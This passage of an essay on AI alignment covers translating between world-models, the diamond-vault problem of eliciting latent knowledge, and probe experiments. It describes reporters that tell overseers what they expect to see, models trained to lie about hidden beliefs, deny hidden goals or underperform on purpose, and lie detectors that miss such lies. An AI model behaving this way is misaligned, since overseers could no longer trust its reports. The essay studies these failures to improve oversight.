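In one example, someone sends a million random bits through a channel. The first agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, but gives a probability of $2^{-50}$, about one in a quadrillion, to the output being unrelated random bits. The second agent reverses these probabilities. The divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, tiny compared with a million-bit message. But the first agent's natural latent is the whole message, while the second agent's is empty, because it is almost certain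 that the output is unrelated to the input. Each latent meets the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

One reader of the essay replied that concepts should behave this way. A short paper about a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, although it contains far less information than a brain does. This seems right, because a divergence of 50 bits corresponds to odds of a quadrillion to one, so the two agents hold very different beliefs about the channel. The example is a good reason not to infer shared concepts from a seemingly small divergence, but it does not show that ordinary small disagreements have the same effect.

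The essay also offers a partial fix, which is to build a latent variable by *resampling*, drawing a new value for each observable given the others. The two agents' resampled latent variables still differ by about a million bits, but the agents now agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies for the observables. The essay proves a general bound of this kind, which weakens as the number of observables grows.

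A simpler reply is to apply the theorem only where the two sides agree. A reader of *Why Care About Natural Latents?* pointed out that AI systems can learn from variables that people learn little from. The answer was that the two sides can learn from different sources and disagree about the rest of the world, as long as they make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$.

This would work for a Newtonian and a follower of Einstein who watch slow metal balls collide. One series of collisions gives almost the same estimate of a ball's mass as another, and someone who already knows the mass learns little about the second series from the first. Mass is therefore close to a natural latent over slow collisions, and the new theory's variables must determine it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use such checks to predict which concepts will carry over into future theories. But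 at low speeds, rest mass and relativistic mass both nearly equal the Newtonian's figure. The theorem doesn't determine which to use when an electron and a positron turn into light, because the two theories disagree about that case.

In the diamond vault, the restriction leaves out the cases that matter most. Suppose a camera points at the pedestal and a scale sits under it. On ordinary days they agree, and the judge treats "the diamond is in place" as the variable that can be read from either. The successor's model must determine that variable. But if a thief takes the diamond and fakes both readings, the variable still has the value "in place". The theorem guarantees a translation only of what the camera and the scale both show, while the judge cares about whether the diamond is actually there.

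The two sides must also divide the observables in the same way. The four bits in the example with private bits are two copies of $C$, plus $A$ and $B$. If each observable has one copy of $C$ and one private bit, $C$ is a natural latent. If one observable has both copies of $C$ and the other has both private bits, the observables are independent and the natural latent is empty. Wentworth and Lorell usually have in mind observables from separate places or times, so the two sides have an obvious division to try first.

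### Condensation

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists natural latents and a theory called *condensation* as approaches to the question of whether two models that make the same predictions must have translatable variables. Sam Eisenstat introduced condensation in a 2025 paper. The theory starts from a list of *given* variables, which need not be observations, and describes how to use many latent variables to organise information about all of them at once.

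The essay *Condensation* explains the theory by comparing it to an information desk. Each notebook behind the desk has tags for the questions it helps to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a tag for any of them. The questions stand for the given variables and the notebooks for latent variables. The notebooks tagged with a question must be enough to answer it, so the total amount of text fetched can never be less than the joint entropy of the answers. A *perfect condensation* reaches this minimum for every possible set of questions.

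*Elementary condensation* gives a small example. A coin flip selects a topic, animals or tools, and three words then follow at random, each either "cat" or "dog" for animals, or "hammer" or "saw" for tools. The topic and each choice of word contribute 1 bit each, so any two words together contain 3 bits. If each word has only its own notebook, the clerk reads 4 bits to answer a question about two words, because both notebooks include the topic. Moving the topic to a separate notebook, tagged with all three words, reduces this to 3 bits. If that notebook lacks the first word's tag, the first word's own notebook has to repeat the topic, and the clerk again reads 4 bits to answer a question about the first two words.

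The conditions for a perfect condensation resemble those for a natural latent. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* explains that each latent variable must be a function of any one of the given variables it is tagged with, which is a form of redundancy. The latent variables must also form a hierarchy, in which those with more tags account for the dependence among those with fewer.

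Eisenstat proves that if two agents have perfect condensations of the same given variables, then for any set of tags, the first agent's latent variables that have at least those tags together determine the second agent's, and vice versa. If the condensations are only approximately perfect, some of the information may end up under neighbouring tags, and recovering it may require a slightly larger group of latent variables.

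Condensation also excludes some successors that Wentworth and Lorell allow. One is the earlier successor whose latent variable was "$C$ together with $A$". It needs that variable to reconstruct both observables, so the variable has both tags. Answering a question about $X_2$ alone then requires 3 bits, for $C$, $A$ and $B$, although $X_2$ contains only 2. The latent variable still mediates, but it is not part of a perfect condensation. A judge who relies on Eisenstat's theorem therefore has to know that the successor organises its concepts efficiently, which is harder to establish than mediation.

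The summary also shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result. One can turn a natural latent into a condensation by tagging it with every observable and storing each observable separately under its own tag. Conversely, a condensation provides a weaker kind of natural latent for any group of given variables. This latent can be recovered from all but one of the variables in the group, but not always from a single variable.

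Condensation does not solve the problem of noise. If one stores $C$ and the two random flips from the noisy example, a question about $X_1$ alone requires 1.469 bits instead of 1. If one stores the two readings separately, a question about both requires 2 bits instead of 1.680. The essay *Condensation* notes that for some variables even an approximately perfect condensation is impossible. The theory also does not account for the computation needed to use the notebooks. Someone also has to choose the given variables, and that choice already imposes a way of dividing up the world.

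*Research directions in condensation* outlines what might hold under weaker conditions. If the latent variables' sets of tags differ enough from one another, the two agents' latent variables should match one to one. Otherwise, each latent variable may correspond only to a small group of the other agent's. Suppose two agents summarise a long random walk, each recording its position at a different set of moments. A record kept by one agent may match none of the other's, but a few of the other's records together should nearly determine it. A judge might then have to read several of the successor's concepts together to recover one of its own.

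*Elementary condensation* also used the theory's cost measure to compare ways of extracting concepts from data and from small language models. On artificial data with seven known shared concepts, a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a few active features, achieved 86 percent of the possible improvement. When the shared concept was which of 50 words came first, the autoencoder did worse than a standard statistical method because it split that concept into many yes-or-no features. Eisenstat's theorem suggests that two separately trained autoencoders with low costs should find the same concepts under the same tags, but the experiment did not test this.

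## Why the existence of a translation proves little

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees a translation only for concepts that meet strict conditions. But if a judge accepts any map at all, a translation almost always exists. Some map will make the judge's claims true of the successor, whatever the successor represents, as long as it has enough distinguishable states and the claims are consistent.

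Suppose a successor has eight distinguishable states, and the judge wants to know in which of them the diamond is on its pedestal. A reading of "the diamond is there" assigns a yes or a no to each state, so there are 2⁸ = 256 readings. The judge inspects the vault while the successor is in each of five states and labels them correctly. Eight readings still fit these labels, one for each way of filling in the other three states. For any one of those three, four of the eight readings give "yes" and four give "no", so the judge learns nothing about it from the labels.

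Suppose each state consists of three digits. The first is 1 if the diamond was on the pedestal this morning, the second is 1 if someone has since moved it on or off, and the third is 1 if the air conditioning is running. The diamond is on the pedestal now if exactly one of the first two digits is 1. The judge can see the digits but doesn't know what they record.

| State | Judge's label | Correct reading | Rival reading |
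|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no |
| 001 | no | no | no |
| 010 | yes | yes | yes |
| 011 | none | yes | no |
| 100 | yes | yes | yes |
| 101 | none | yes | no |
| 110 | none | no | yes |
| 111 | no | no | no |

The rival reading is "the third digit is 0 and at least one of the first two is 1". It fits all five labels and is wrong about all the other states.

### Newman's objection to Russell

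In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared this knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture. Two collections have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, if one draws a dot for each person in a group and joins the dots of people who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people.

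Newman objected that a claim about structure alone is almost empty. Suppose a physicist claims only that the unperceived world contains four events and that some relation arranges them in a ring. For any four events, one can list four pairs that form a ring, so the physicist has told us only that there are four events.

Newman argued that requiring a real relation to be more than a list of pairs does not exclude trivial relations. In his example, four events are named a, α, β and γ, and a pattern connects a to each of the others. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces this pattern, and it is more than a list. It seems too trivial to be what physicists discover, but Russell had no way to exclude it, because we cannot tell which relations are important if we know only which events they connect.

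Russell wrote to Newman in April 1928 that his own claim was "either false or trivial". He explained that he had always also assumed that perceived and unperceived events can overlap in space and time, and that we know this relation from experience. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the printed letter is missing a crucial "not", so reconstructing Russell's view from it requires some care.

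Sharing observables with the successor gives a judge only a small advantage over Russell's physicist, as Demopoulos and Friedman explain in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. Suppose we fix the meaning of every observational term and replace the theoretical terms with placeholders, so that the theory claims only that some properties and relations fit its pattern. This weaker claim is true whenever the theory is consistent, its observable consequences are true and the world contains the right number of things. A judge who finds that some arrangement of the successor's latent variables fits the pattern of its own variables has therefore learned little more than it could by checking predictions.

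### Putnam's permutations

Hilary Putnam developed a similar argument about the reference of words in two papers and a book published between 1977 and 1981. Suppose a diamond is on a pedestal and an egg is on a shelf. Let "the diamond" refer to the egg and "the egg" to the diamond. Then let "is on the pedestal" apply to the egg when the diamond is on the pedestal, and to the diamond when the egg is. The sentence "the diamond is on the pedestal" is true in exactly the same circumstances as before.

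The trick works for any *permutation* π, a rule that exchanges objects for one another without losing or merging any. A name that referred to the object $n$ now refers to $\pi(n)$, and a predicate that applied to $x$ now applies to $\pi(x)$. The two changes cancel out, so every sentence keeps its truth value.

Putnam extended the argument to sentences about what might have happened. His example reinterprets "cat" to refer to cherries and "mat" to refer to trees in any situation where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree. Further clauses set what the words refer to in other situations, so that "a cat is on a mat" stays true in exactly the same possible situations as before. Even complete agreement about which sentences would be true in which situations does not settle what the words in them refer to.

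A permutation leaves false sentences false, but a more general version of the argument can make a false theory true. As Demopoulos and Friedman describe it, this version starts with a consistent theory and an abstract model of it, a collection of mathematical objects for which all its sentences hold. If the model has as many objects as the world, one can pair them off and let each theoretical term refer to the real things paired with its objects in the model. Every sentence of the theory is then true. If the construction is restricted to theories that get the observations right, it makes all of those equally true.

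### A translator that always agrees with its teacher

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer c.trout applied this reasoning to reporters in *For ELK Truth Is Mostly a Distraction*, a post on the AI safety website Alignment Forum. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Christiano and colleagues illustrated with the diamond vault.) Suppose that a reporter always interprets the predictor's internal state and answers truthfully under that interpretation. If the only feedback comes from a human teacher, training will favour whichever interpretation makes the teacher's answers true, including the mistaken ones. "Diamond" can even refer to whatever the predictor uses to represent eggs, if that makes the answers fit. Someone who translates between two human languages can learn from phrases that speakers have already matched, but the predictor gives no feedback when a translation is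 wrong.

More questions would expose interpretations that fit by accident, but a reporter could also work out what the teacher would answer and then construct an interpretation that makes that answer true. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that every consistent set of sentences in the standard logical language is true under some interpretation. The existence of an interpretation that makes the reporter's answers true therefore shows only that the answers are consistent with one another. The judge needs them to be true under the intended interpretation, in which "diamond" is matched to the predictor's representation of diamonds.

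The argument shows that such a reporter could exist, not that training would produce one, and c.trout leaves open whether a network could learn to construct these interpretations. Gödel's theorem also doesn't guarantee that an interpretation will fit inside a particular network. A designer could demand a single interpretation for all answers, which would exclude a reporter that invents a new one each time but not one that uses the same thoroughly scrambled interpretation every time.

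### Matching any algorithm to any network

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks often use a stricter test than agreement with labels. Under *causal abstraction*, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test also becomes trivial when the map between the network's states and the algorithm's variables is unrestricted.

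One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The algorithm outputs the other name. Replacing the variable's value with the value from a sentence in which the first person is the giver changes the answer to "Kristi".

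To make the same change in a network, researchers have to find the variable in its activation vectors. They use an *alignment map*, an invertible function φ that turns a layer's activation vector into a new list of numbers of the same length. One block of the new list stands for the variable. The researchers compute the list for both sentences, copy the block from one into the other, apply φ⁻¹ to the altered list and let the network finish its calculation. They train φ to make the network's answers after these swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The share of test cases in which the answers match is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*.

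The theorem of Sutter and colleagues applies to any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation vector in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
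- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, some alignment map makes the network match the algorithm perfectly under interventions that use values from actual inputs. Roughly, since different inputs have different activation vectors, φ can identify the input and attach whatever value the algorithm would compute for it. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can return an activation vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map may therefore perform all the computation that the researchers wanted to find in the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting, and the proof does not show that anyone could learn the map from limited data.

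Their experiments show that such maps can often be learned. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to answer yes if the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the variables recording whether each pair was equal were much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the kind of map. A non-linear map also reached more than 80 percent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

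They then tried the sentence task on language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100 percent interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size. The untrained models couldn't identify who had received the mango, but their random weights preserved enough information about the sentence for the map to recover the answer.

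Not every algorithm was easy to match. For an algorithm that copies the first of the four vectors, accuracy stayed at around 50 percent with every kind of map, probably because even the non-linear map was too small. The maps for the language models also did badly when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. This is promising for a judge, because a map that captures a general variable should not depend on particular names.

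The researchers also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, but as training continued, maps with only one or two layers also reached 100 percent accuracy. A linear map came close only once the model was fully trained, and its accuracy rose roughly as the model's did.

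This pattern is more informative than any single score. It suggests that the model gradually came to do computation that the map had been doing, and a judge could look for the same change in a successor. c.trout similarly recommends tracking each of a predictor's terms from when it first appears in training. But Sutter and colleagues could not formalize their intuition about the linear map. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

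### Restricting the map

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A judge who allows only linear maps may miss information that the network uses, but if any map is allowed, the judge can find whatever it looks for.

The eight-state example shows how requiring a reading to be linear can mislead the judge. A linear reading gives each digit a weight and answers "yes" when the total exceeds a threshold. Only 104 of the 256 readings are linear, and only one of those, the rival reading, fits the judge's five labels. Its weights are 1, 1 and −2, and its threshold is 0.5. The correct reading isn't linear, because no weights can pick out the cases in which exactly one of two digits is 1. The requirement therefore leaves the judge with a single reading, which is wrong about all three unlabelled states.

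Real networks encode many concepts in a roughly linear way, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are exceptions. Linearity can also be too weak a restriction. Unless the examples are arranged in a special way, a linear rule on the 768 numbers of Vafa and colleagues' orbit network can fit any set of yes-or-no labels for up to 769 examples, and half of all possible sets for 1,538. A linear map therefore means little unless the judge has many more examples than the vector has numbers, or tests the map on new ones.

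A penalty on complexity is more flexible, because it can allow non-linear maps but count each additional rule against them. This excludes a map that lists an answer for every case. But simplicity depends on the language. With only "and", "or" and "not", the shortest rule that fits the judge's labels is again the rival, which uses each digit once. The correct rule, "the first or the second, and not both", has to use the first two digits twice. If "exactly one of" is a basic expression, the correct rule becomes the shorter one.

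Philosophers have tried to block Newman's and Putnam's arguments by giving some vocabularies a special status. In 1928, Rudolf Carnap proposed treating the difference between natural relations and arbitrary lists as a basic concept of logic, but Demopoulos and Friedman deny that it belongs to logic. David Lewis replied to Putnam in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that some classes of things are objectively more natural than others, and that our words refer to the natural ones where they can. Lewis may be right about reference, but a judge and a successor with different ontologies are likely to disagree about which classes are natural. The judge's own concept may also be unnatural by any standard the successor would use. Ptolemy's "planet", for example, is a miscellaneous group to a modern astronomer.

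*Control tasks* measure how much of a map's success could come from the map itself rather than from the world-model. They come from work on *probes*, small models that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activation vectors. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same kind of probe to predict labels that they had assigned to words at random. If the probe learns those almost as well, its success with nouns may be memorisation. In the vault example, an unrestricted reading can fit any five labels, so fitting the real ones is no evidence that the reading is correct.

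The comparison gives a judge a baseline, but a probe powerful enough to memorise random labels may fail it even when it has found a real variable. A probe that passes may have found something the network stores but never uses.

Requiring agreement under interventions addresses this last problem. Suppose the successor also predicts the weight on a scale under the pedestal. The judge can change state 100 to 101 and see that the predicted weight stays the same, although the rival reading switches from "yes" to "no". The rival reading therefore depends on a digit unrelated to the diamond. But this test works only because the judge chose in advance to treat each digit as a separate variable. If the judge may first re-express the state with any invertible map, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues applies, and the test can no longer rule out the rival reading.

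The test can also reject a correct reading. If a network stores the same fact in two places, changing one copy may have no effect because the network relies on the other. An intervention may also combine values that never occur together, in which case the network's response is weak evidence of how it normally works.

*Relational Observables, Quiddities, and Structural Realism* (2025) offers a related answer to Newman. If the world's structure includes facts about what is possible and necessary, and observable things are essentially tied to their places in it, then we can't hold the observable part fixed and rearrange the rest. This blocks the usual form of Newman's argument. It helps less against Putnam's cats and cherries, because that reinterpretation already preserves what is true in every possible situation. To reject Putnam's reinterpretation, we have to object that the meaning of "cat"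 changes from one situation to another, which is an objection to its complexity.

### Translating there and back

Another way to restrict translation is to require that translating a term into the other ontology and back gives the original term. De Blanc's corridor maps had to do this approximately. Logicians have an exact version. Two theories are *definitionally equivalent* if each can define the other's terms and the two have the same consequences once these definitions are added. For example, one theory of order might use "less than" and another "less than or equal to". The first can define "x is less than or equal to y" as "x is less than y, or x is y". The second can define "x is less than y" as "x is less than or equal to y, and x is not y". Substituting one definition into the other gives back the original term.

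Definitional equivalence requires the two theories to have the same objects. *Morita equivalence* relaxes this requirement by letting each theory construct new kinds of object from its own, by forming pairs, combining or dividing kinds, or treating several objects as one. For example, one version of plane geometry has only points as its basic objects, and another has only lines. The first can construct a line from two points, and count two such pairs as the same line if all their points lie on one line. The second can construct a point from two lines that cross. The theories are Morita equivalent but not definitionally equivalent.

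Both standards are too strict for a judge because they exclude translations that lose information in either direction. A successor that splits Rain into Rain-1 and Rain-2 fails if the judge's vocabulary cannot distinguish the two. Relativity also fails against Newton's theory, because the two agree only approximately. A judge is usually interested in a successor because it contains information the judge lacks, and requiring an exact round trip excludes such successors.

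The judge could require only that its own terms are unchanged after translation into the successor's terms and back. That would allow the successor to have extra concepts, but it would still accept Putnam's permutations. Even the strict test cannot detect an exchange of the diamond and the egg, because exchanging them twice returns both to their original places. Similarly, a theory of who knows whom and a theory of which dots are joined by lines can be definitionally equivalent, although one is about people and the other about ink.

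Combining the restrictions excludes many more maps, but a wrong map could still pass all of them if the judge relies on the camera. Suppose the map translates "the diamond is there" as "the camera shows a diamond". The successor has to predict the camera image, so it may well represent what the camera shows in a simple, even linear, way. The map would then do much better than one trained on random labels, and interventions on the variable it picks out would change the predicted image as expected. The map would also fit every label that the judge could supply from the camera. The restrictions are good at excluding variables that exist only in the map, but this variable really is in the successor's world-model, even though it isn't the one the judge asked about.

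## Telling a faithful translator from one that imitates the judge

Christiano and colleagues study how to train an AI system to report what it knows about things its overseers cannot observe, a problem they call *eliciting latent knowledge*. Their central example is a reporter that confuses the diamond in a vault with its image on camera. They want a method for training the reporter that works however the predictor represents the world.

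### Two reporters with the same training record

To make the problem precise, they suppose that the predictor's world-model is a *Bayes net*, a set of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The people who train the reporter use a different Bayes net, which might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a separate variable for what is at each point in space.

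The reporter they want, the *direct translator*, works out the people's variables from the predictor's. To locate the diamond, it searches the points in space until it finds it, then picks the value of the people's variable that covers that point. The reporter they fear, the *human simulator*, takes only the planned actions and the video from the predictor and answers with what a person who saw them would conclude.

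The trainers can reward only answers that they can check. They might let a weak AI system run the vault, so that anyone who watches the video can tell what happened. The reporters would answer the question "Is the diamond on its pedestal?" as follows:

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond in place | yes | yes |
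| A clumsy thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | no | no |
| A skilled thief takes it and fakes the video | The diamond in place | no | yes |

The trainers can label the first two cases, and both reporters get them right, so more examples of those kinds don't help. Only the third case separates the reporters, and the trainers would label it "yes" themselves. Examples of the third kind do harm if the trainers mislabel them, because the human simulator gives the same wrong answers and the direct translator does not. Christiano and colleagues think it is not obvious which reporter training would find, and they want a method that does not depend on luck.

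### Why different ontologies favour the simulator

The trainers could try to favour the direct translator by penalising complicated reporters, but this may favour the simulator instead if the predictor's ontology is far enough from the human one. The translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor, but these rules grow as the two ontologies diverge. The simulator needs a complete model of how people draw conclusions, and the size of that model does not depend on the predictor.

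Suppose the simulator takes a million parameters, and the translator takes 300,000 for each layer of description between people's concepts and the predictor's. If the layers are rigid bodies, molecules, atoms and fields, a translator for a predictor that works with atoms crosses three layers and takes 900,000 parameters, so the penalty selects the translator. If the predictor works with fields, the translator takes 1.2 million and the penalty selects the simulator. The penalty therefore fails when the judge most needs a translator, because many layers separate people's concepts from the predictor's.

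Penalising computing time has a similar problem. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, but even looking up an answer may be slow if the predictor has ten trillion variables. The simulator's work depends on how hard it is to draw conclusions within people's own world-model, which may be easy in all the training cases. Christiano and colleagues find this remedy more promising, because a clever choice of training cases might give the translator a lasting advantage in speed.

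### Better labels and earlier answers

Another remedy is to let a person operate the vault and label the results. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one of them. Someone who watches the video may check for a few of the others, find no sign of them and conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copies this observer would now give wrong answers in training.

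The counterexample is a reporter that reasons within people's world-model, but more thoroughly than any observer. It checks all hundred flaws, so it matches the operator's labels. It fails later, when the AI system that runs the vault exploits a fact about transistors that nobody knows. The trainers could use AI assistants to learn more physics first, but they may not have the resources to learn everything the predictor has learned. They could also adopt whatever world-model predicts best, but it may contain nothing they recognise as a diamond, in which case they could label only the observations.

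As a third remedy, the trainers could penalise a reporter for reading variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, and the simulator needs the video to answer, whereas the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a thief takes the diamond.

But a thief might first rig the camera to show the diamond forever, then take the diamond later only if there is no chance of discovery. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the diamond is safe. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as the predictor has computed either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is can finish earlier than the direct translator, but it will also answer "yes" when the diamond has been stolen.

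These counterexamples show that particular methods fail, but not that the problem has no solution. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of about 50 percent that a solution exists for the worst case.

### A theorem about training on behaviour

Friedl and colleagues turned part of this argument into a theorem in June 2026. They use *causal influence diagrams*, graphs whose nodes stand for chance events, an agent's decisions and its reward. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow into a decision marks something the agent observes before deciding. One diagram describes the real environment and a second describes the agent's model of it.

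An answer is *truthful* if it is correct in the real environment. It is *honest* if no other answer is more probable in the agent's model. Formally, if the agent observes $o$, the answer $y$ to a question about the variable $Y$ is honest when

$$P_{\text{agent}}(Y=y\mid o)\ \ge\ P_{\text{agent}}(Y=y'\mid o)\quad\text{for every possible value } y'.$$

A football referee whose linesmen are right 99 percent of the time will sometimes make an honest but wrong call by relying on them. A referee who ignores the linesmen because he wrongly believes they have taken bribes will sometimes do so too.

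Suppose video officials who never make mistakes check every call, and each referee is rewarded for correct calls. Both referees then do best by making the call they think is most likely to be right. Correct feedback therefore encourages honesty, even in an agent with false beliefs. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones.

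Feedback with errors can have the opposite effect. Suppose an evaluator mislabels the 2 percent of training cases that contain a certain kind of fake diamond. An agent that learns to repeat these mistakes earns the full reward, while an honest agent earns 98 percent of it. Under some technical conditions, every agent that earns the maximum reward in such training is dishonest. If the mislabeled 2 percent are random instead, the agent cannot predict them, so the true answer is still its best guess at what the evaluator will reward.

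The impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. An agent that aims to give the true answer and one that aims to match the evaluator earn the same reward in every training situation. A training method that depends only on the agent's behaviour, and does not favour one agent over another when both perform optimally in training, may produce either. Such a method therefore cannot guarantee an honest agent, even when all its feedback is correct.

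This result depends on the assumption of indifference, from which it follows almost immediately. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either one. The result is only about certainty, so a method that produced honest agents 99 times out of 100 would not contradict it. Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, and this tendency may well favour honesty, but developers cannot rely on it if they do not know whether it does.

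Access to the reporter's internals could make it possible to tell the translator from the simulator even when they give the same answers, because they can compute those answers differently. Only the simulator has to use the predicted video. The theorem does not cover methods that reward a reporter for how it computes its answers. But the penalties on complexity, computing time and late variables were all attempts at such a method, and their counterexamples suggest that it is easier to find a method the theorem does not cover than a penalty that reliably picks the translator.

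### Probes on models that answer wrongly

Experimenters can test a simple version of the problem by training a language model to give wrong answers and then using a probe as the reporter. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models, one for each combination of 12 question sets and eight base models. The models answered correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and made systematic errors when "Bob" did. In the addition task, for example, a model with "Bob" in its prompt accepted a sum only if the first digit was one too high, so it accepted 23 + 45 = 78 and rejected 23 + 45 = 68.

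The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts. They point out that such a probe could learn to track either the right answer or whatever the model is about to output, since the two agree on those prompts. This is the same kind of ambiguity as in the vault, except that the alternative to the truth is the model's own answer rather than the judge's belief.

The probes mostly tracked the truth when the researchers applied them to Bob's prompts. The researchers measured this by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true item higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best kind of probe recovered 89 percent of the AUROC gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75 percent, an AUROC of about 0.79.

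Probes on the middle layers did this more reliably than probes on the late layers, where the answer the model is about to give may dominate. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did almost as well on trusted questions as at the best layer. A judge could follow this rule without knowing the answers to the hard questions. But the models and the researchers shared the concepts involved, such as the sum of two numbers, so the experiment provides little evidence about a foreign ontology.

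A successful probe may also be computing part of the answer itself, as the unrestricted maps of Sutter and colleagues could. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes recovered the correct result with more than 90 percent accuracy, even when the model had answered wrongly. The probes might have found the two numbers in the activations and learned to do the arithmetic. The paper suggests that the model held partial, noisy information about the result, which the probes refined.

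Sometimes the judge does not need a probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, and the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" separated them with an AUROC of 0.89. "Yes" always scored higher, but the gap tended to be larger for valid conclusions, so changing the gap required for a "yes" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent.

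In a second task, the model had to track an ant through a long series of moves on a grid. The probe reached only 0.58 and the scores 0.54, so there was little for any reporter to find. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the model conceals the right one, that its threshold is in the wrong place, or that it never worked out the answer.

### Probes outside their training cases

A probe that works on the cases a judge can label may have learned something that only coincides with truth in those cases. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on simple statements without the word "not". In some early layers, they separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but on the negated versions their AUROC was close to 0, which means they almost always scored false statements as truer than true ones. They may have learned whether the words of a sentence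 belong together, which would make "Paris is not in France" look true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes with an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of material they were trained on failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Training on every kind of lie at once fixed this, but a judge can train a probe only on the kinds of lie that somebody has already identified.

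In the most careful recent test, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 versions of two language models to hide something. One version assumes that the user is female. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes the feminine *allée*, but when the user asks directly, it denies having any information about their gender. A model that has learned to deny something may no longer represent it as true, so the researchers kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning clearly contained the hidden belief.

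They compared three detectors on these models and on models that they had only prompted to lie. The first was a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The second was a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?" The third used only the model's probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" to 50 unrelated questions, not its activations. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

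| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Both probes still ranked a trained lie above an honest answer about three times out of four, so the threshold caused part of the failure. Cooney and colleagues had set it using ordinary conversations, as a judge without labelled lies would have to. They also found an error in the 2025 study's threshold code. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the published probe catches 73.2 percent of lies, not 96 percent.

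*Telling FIBS* (2026) gives more encouraging figures for eight models trained to deny hidden goals. Its probe had a median AUROC of 0.91. An *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, resembles the reporter in the vault and reached 0.94. But the models' self-reports also reached 0.91, so the probe added little on average. On a model trained to underperform in mathematics, all four kinds of probe scored only 0.60 to 0.64. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the reporter inside the model, as an alternate persona with direct access to its internal states, but the persona must still learn to report from cases that its trainers can check.

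### Establishing what a model represents as true

All these experiments need an independent way to find out what the model represents as true. Cooney and colleagues used the model's written reasoning. A language model that read this reasoning detected the trained lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They acknowledge that this is circular. Researchers can confirm that a model is lying only if they already have a method that reveals its belief, so the tests leave out lies that no method can reveal.

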